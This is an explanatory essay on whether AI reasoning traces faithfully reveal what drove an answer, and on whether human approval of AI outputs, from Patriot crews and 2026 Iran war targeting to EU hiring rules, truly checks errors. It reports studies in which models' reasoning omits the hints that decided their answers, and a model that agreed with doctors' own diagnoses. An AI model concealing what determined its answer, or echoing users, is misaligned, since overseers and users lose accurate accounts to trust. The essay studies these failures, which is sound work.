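A reasoning trace appears to record how the model reached its answer. To test whether it does, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, though researchers have to allow for answers that vary even without a hint. If the hint did cause the change, a faithful trace would mention it.

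Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models a few solved examples before each question and rearranged the options so that the right answer to every example was A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong. Their explanations argued plausibly for A using facts from the question and almost never mentioned the pattern.

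Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the researchers had asked them to. Developers train newer reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering, but the reasoning these models show is still often incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent.

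When traces often omit what influenced an answer, a reader learns little from a trace that mentions no outside influence. Suppose a hint determines the answer in 20 of 100 cases, and the trace mentions the hint in five of those 20. The other 95 traces don't mention it, but in 15 of them, or about 16 per cent, the answer still depends on the hint. Seeing no mention of the hint therefore lowers the probability that it determined the answer only from 20 per cent to about 16.

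*Lie to Me* (2026) examines the same question in more recent reasoning models. It cites a paper arguing that the measured rate depends on how researchers decide whether a trace has mentioned the hint. For example, a model might note that a professor favours B without stating that this determined its answer. Scoring methods could differ on whether that counts as faithful, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable.

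*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the gap between a model's reasoning and its answer. Many people never open the reasoning, so they may miss an influence that appears there but not in the answer. The paper also cites a 2025 article in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that reasoning can be highly informative even when it fails tests of whether it mentions what influenced the answer. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but if it needs many steps to use a piece of information, it is more likely to have to write them down, where a reader can see them.

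Users can't be expected to detect unfaithful reasoning on their own. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw only unfaithful explanations found them as trustworthy as other people found faithful ones. This isn't surprising, because an unfaithful explanation can be accurate in every sentence and omit only the factor that decided the answer.

### Checking an argument and learning how an answer arose

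For a single decision, Fok and Weld think an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether the user can verify the answer with it. If an AI guesses a path through a maze and then makes up a story about how it found the path, the path is still valid. People also reach answers by intuition and justify them later. Conversely, a complete list of the numbers inside a model would be a perfectly faithful account of its computation but useless to a doctor.

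How an AI reached its answer doesn't matter when the user can check the answer completely. But most explanations of medical advice support an answer without proving it, and then how the AI reached it can matter. Suppose an emergency doctor types that she suspects an infection, and the tool agrees, citing the patient's fever and raised white cell count. She can confirm both, and both are evidence of infection however the tool reached its answer. But she may also treat the tool's agreement as a second opinion. If the tool agreed only because of what she had typed, as GPT-4 seems to have done with some physicians in Everett and colleagues' study, its agreement adds no evidence beyond the fever and the blood count. She couldn't discover this by checking the reasons, because they are true.

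The doctor could find out more by asking the question again without her own diagnosis. This resembles the hint experiments in reverse, and it doesn't depend on the model describing its reasoning honestly. Asking again takes time, but a hospital could spare her that by designing the tool to answer before it receives her opinion.

How an AI reached its answer matters more to people responsible for many decisions. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. The diagnosis may still be right for that patient, so the highlight doesn't settle what the doctor should do. For the hospital, the highlight is a warning that the software may fail on scans without such marks. The true cause also matters to someone refused a loan, because a lender could give sound financial reasons for a refusal that depended on the applicant's neighbourhood.

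Researchers are trying to get this information from inside the model instead of from the text it writes. Conklin and North propose a workspace that would separately label a model's written reasons, its outside sources and measurements of its internal activity, so that users don't confuse them. They also cite a study in which the internal measurements it tested didn't help AI agents predict how a model would behave in changed circumstances. Their planned trial will compare the workspace with ordinary chat and with chat that shows the raw reasoning. They will count how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice because, they note, making reasoning easier to read doesn't necessarily improve decisions.

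## When a person must approve the output: military targeting and European law

Confidence scores and displayed reasoning don't reliably help people catch an AI's mistakes, but an institution can still require a person to approve each output before anyone acts on it. Armed forces do this with targets, and European law will soon require human oversight of AI used in hiring and lending. Such a rule makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision, but it stops bad recommendations only if the approver has the time and information to recognise them.

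### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them as aircraft or missiles, and can shoot them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units killed three people when they shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April.

The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado in 2004. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

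The board found that the system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot unit's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't easily compare their screen with the wider picture of the airspace. A person approved the shot, but almost everything they knew came from the system that had made the mistake.

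Training made the crew less likely to refuse. The board found that crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised against generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

False alarms were also likely to outnumber real missiles of this type. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot units were in the field. If the software classified friendly aircraft correctly on 99.99 per cent of those sorties, it would still mistake about four for missiles. If the enemy fired one real missile of that type, crews would then see about five alarms, four of them false. The board described the Patriot's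 operation as largely automatic, which suits a heavy missile attack, and recommended giving operators more control, with new displays and training to support it.

The Navy jet's case shows how unclear the act of approval can be. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer who saw what seemed to be a ballistic missile ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. One unit was in automatic mode, so making its launchers ready was enough to cause a launch.

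### Choosing targets in Iran

When the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, its forces used a targeting platform called Maven Smart System, whose main contractor is Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the platform works. It puts drone video, satellite images and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target, and analysts review the label. The platform can then rank the aircraft and weapons available for a strike, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

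American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what they could strike before Maven. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets that day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven helped identify the top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role for Claude, mainly scanning and summarising documents. AI clearly helped, but it's less clear how many of the targets it proposed and how many it only sorted.

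The military's case for using AI in targeting is mostly about speed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets in weeks and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). Speed matters because a missile launcher that analysts find today may be gone tomorrow. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

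Targeting can speed up without people spending less time analysing each target. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before tools like Maven, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and about 3 per cent analysing it. If that was typical, 100 hours of work on a target included three hours of analysis. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could process about 33 times as many targets, so a tenfold increase would not require them to analyse each one less.

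"Days into seconds" is harder to explain. Three per cent of a single day is 43 minutes, so a process that takes seconds can include as much analysis as before only if people did it in advance. People had already analysed many fixed targets, sometimes years earlier, so reviewers needed to know whether that analysis was still correct.

### Evidence that approval may not be control

Adm. Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in a video statement quoted by Newswav that humans "will always make final decisions" about what to shoot. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They probably spoke at the hearing described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), where witnesses included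 Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch.

The commission's record also includes a June joint statement on AI in warfare. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026) reports that more than 200 groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. They argued that having a human in the loop risks becoming a way of "rubber-stamping" killing at greater speed and scale.

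Feldstein told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and make sure that a target is legitimate. Feldstein also warned that a design flaw can have outsized effects because software handles so much of the process of turning intelligence into recommendations. The Air Force's AI-generated battle plans had the same weakness, since one missing variable could spoil every plan on a list.

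Cooper's assurance and the witnesses' warning are compatible, because a person can make every final decision and still have no good way to recognise a mistake. Neither side's public case includes figures showing how much checking took place. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that would be the time per decision only if one person approved them all in sequence that day. Ten people working in parallel would have had over 14 minutes for each, and some of the review took place before the war began. Stanley's figure of 13,000 strikes doesn't show that the checking worked, because it includes every target hit, whether or not the target was correct.

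The rules for AI decision support are also incomplete. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons and their operators. The House draft of the annual defence bill would add guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Oyer and O'Shaughnessy (2026) quote the commentator Tsotniashvili, who supports putting the directive into law but wants more specific requirements, so that oversight is "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

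Frequent updates also make oversight harder. Kane and Chaudhry note that Pentagon strategy calls for adopting the newest models within 30 days of release, even though models change constantly and their reliability varies greatly by task. They expect two opposite errors. Operators may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates, or they may lose trust in a model whose failures nobody has mapped and work around it. An approver who has learned where one model tends to fail may have to relearn this for a new model a few months later.

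### The strike on a school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The evidence that the United States was responsible and was using old information is much stronger than the evidence that AI was to blame, though many people blamed AI at once.

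A preliminary military investigation concluded that US forces had carried out the attack after long-outdated coordinates led them to mistake the school for part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base, two officials told The Intercept (2026). The school had once belonged to the base, but a fence had separated the two for about ten years. An official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed the targets apparently didn't know. These officials spoke anonymously. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings, O'Connor reports.

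Reports conflict about AI's role. In March, Albergotti reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who had built the target list. They said the base was probably a "deliberate target", selected long before the war, when the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. If they are right, people made the error before the software was involved, and a tool that compared old and new satellite images might have caught it.

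In July, CNN's sources emphasized instead that the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database. O'Connor adds that media reports, citing officials, also blamed over-reliance on AI, without specifying which output anyone relied on.

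These accounts could all be partly true. People could have put the base on the list, software could have raised its priority, and a reviewer could have trusted the result. Common Dreams reported that House Democrats asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the public can't know the answer to either question, or whether better use of the software would have saved the school.

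If CNN's sources are right, "over-reliance on AI" is at best half of the explanation, because officials trusted a database record too much and an automated warning too little. The warning may have been easy to dismiss if it appeared on many targets, most of them still valid. The New Arab reports that analysts couldn't update everything before the strikes began, so a reviewer who took every warning seriously would have delayed much of the operation. A list of the oldest records closest to homes, schools and hospitals would have shown reviewers which ones to check first.

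Someone asked to approve this target from its record alone would have seen a Guard base, and rechecking the record wouldn't have helped. A recent satellite image or a web search might have revealed the school, which Albergotti notes was included even in Iranian business listings. Reviewers could also have used the Pentagon's no-strike lists of protected places, but a former official told the Associated Press that the lists were known to be out of date and that Hegseth's cuts had stopped his office's work on updating them.

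### A little knowledge of AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) suggests that training that gives approvers only a little knowledge may not stop them from trusting software too much. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft, much as a Patriot crew does, and could change their answers after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an AI.

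People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. How people used the advice also depended on their general trust in AI, the difficulty of the task, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

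The survey didn't teach anyone about AI, so it can't show that a short course would make a sceptical officer too trusting. People who already know about AI differ from others in many ways, such as their education or enthusiasm for technology. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake. Still, the result is a reason for armies to test whether training improves decisions instead of assuming it does. In the trial in Pakistan, 20 hours of AI training didn't protect physicians from wrong advice.

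### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known general rule on human oversight. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help decide who gets public benefits, as well as AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have applied to a system like Maven.

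The company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
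- intervene, or stop it safely

Article 26 adds duties for the organisations that use these systems, such as banks and employers. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who is allowed to reject the software's ranking, but whose manager complains whenever they do, arguably lacks the authority the law requires.

For uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments passed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, which gives employers and banks 16 more months to find out whether their overseers can do what Article 14 expects. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the amendments moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

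The article mentions automation bias, which many oversight rules omit, but being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. It also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A company could provide a clear manual, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and its staff might still approve nearly every wrong recommendation.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each misses 30 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9 per cent. But if both look at the same blurred photograph with the same score beside it, they will tend to miss the same false matches, so the second check will add much less.

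### Why Ben Green distrusts oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some required officials to keep discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them depend on abilities people have mostly not shown in experiments, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. Oversight rules may then do harm by making a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employee who approved the output.

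Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it. By this standard, the Swedish mammography trial is strong evidence because it tested radiologists and software together on the job they would do. Proof that staff had completed training or that the software had an override button would not be enough.

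This may be too pessimistic about people. Quiz teams corrected many of their AIs' mistakes, and cautious physicians kept most of their right answers when a language model contradicted them. Demanding proof also means that patients or applicants must put up with the old procedure while an agency tests a better one. But those successes came from particular people doing particular tasks, which supports Green's main point that an agency should test its own arrangement. Article 14 requires many of the right conditions, but somebody still has to measure whether meeting them leads overseers to catch errors.

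### Recruiters and bankers advised by a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested oversight of the kinds of decisions that Article 14 covers. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fair.

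Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices showed less gender bias but still reflected their own prejudices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

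The experiment supports Green, although it tested one kind of error that is especially hard to see case by case. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally qualified for a job, and a tool recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. A recruiter who sees one recommended man and one rejected woman can't tell whether the tool is biased, because a fair tool would also produce many such pairs. Someone who counts the results for all 200 candidates could spot the difference. An employer that wants to prevent discrimination should therefore check the totals regularly rather than rely on whoever approves each candidate.

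The results with the fair AI also show that overriding a recommendation can make a decision worse. A recruiter who rejects a fair recommendation out of prejudice against women is using the power that Article 14 protects. An employer would have to compare recruiters' overrides with an independent standard to find out whether the overrides were removing bias or adding it.

### How to tell whether approval is a real check

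The override rate alone can't show that staff are not rubber-stamping, though organisations often point to overrides as proof. In the table, three hypothetical people each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| Approver | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Override rate | Approved outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 45 of 100 | 5 of 900 | 5% | 94% |
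| Random | 5 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 5% | 90% |
| Suspicious | 90 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 45% | 98% |

The selective and random approvers have the same override rate, but the random one adds nothing, since 90 per cent of the outputs were right to begin with. The suspicious approver lets through the fewest errors but also rejects 360 sound recommendations. That might be a good trade-off when the output is a target near a school and rejection causes a delay, but it would be a terrible one if it meant refusing loans to 360 people who deserved them.

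Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. If the tool improved until only ten outputs in 1,000 were wrong, the selective approver's override rate would fall from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, even if the approver was as careful as before. The rate would also fall if the tool stayed the same and the approver stopped reading. To tell these two cases apart, an organisation has to record separately how often approvers reject right and wrong outputs, which means finding out later which outputs were right.

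Time per decision is easier to collect, and it can show that a person didn't really check the AI's output. If opening and comparing two satellite images takes at least a minute, someone who approves a target in ten seconds hasn't compared them. A long pause is weaker evidence of a check, because the approver may have spent it rereading the AI's reasons. Software could also record whether the person opened the original image or, in hiring, the applicant's CV, which would show whether they looked at anything besides the recommendation.

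When real errors are rare or take years to discover, an organisation can test its approvers by planting some. Airport security already does this by inserting images of fictional weapons into screeners' X-ray displays and recording whether they notice. A military exercise could include a target recorded as a barracks that recent imagery shows is a playground. The test needs enough planted errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. An approver who catches 15 of 20 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent, whereas catching 150 of 200 would narrow the range to roughly 69 to 81 per cent. The planted errors also have to resemble the tool's real ones, and approvers shouldn't know when they are being tested, or they may be more careful than usual.

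Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. Armed forces can't check answers without records. When reporters asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether it had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, propose that commanders keep auditable records of their reasoning and log possible bias. For a strike like the one on Minab, a useful log would include the age of the intelligence, any warnings on the screen, who dismissed them, and how long that person had spent looking.
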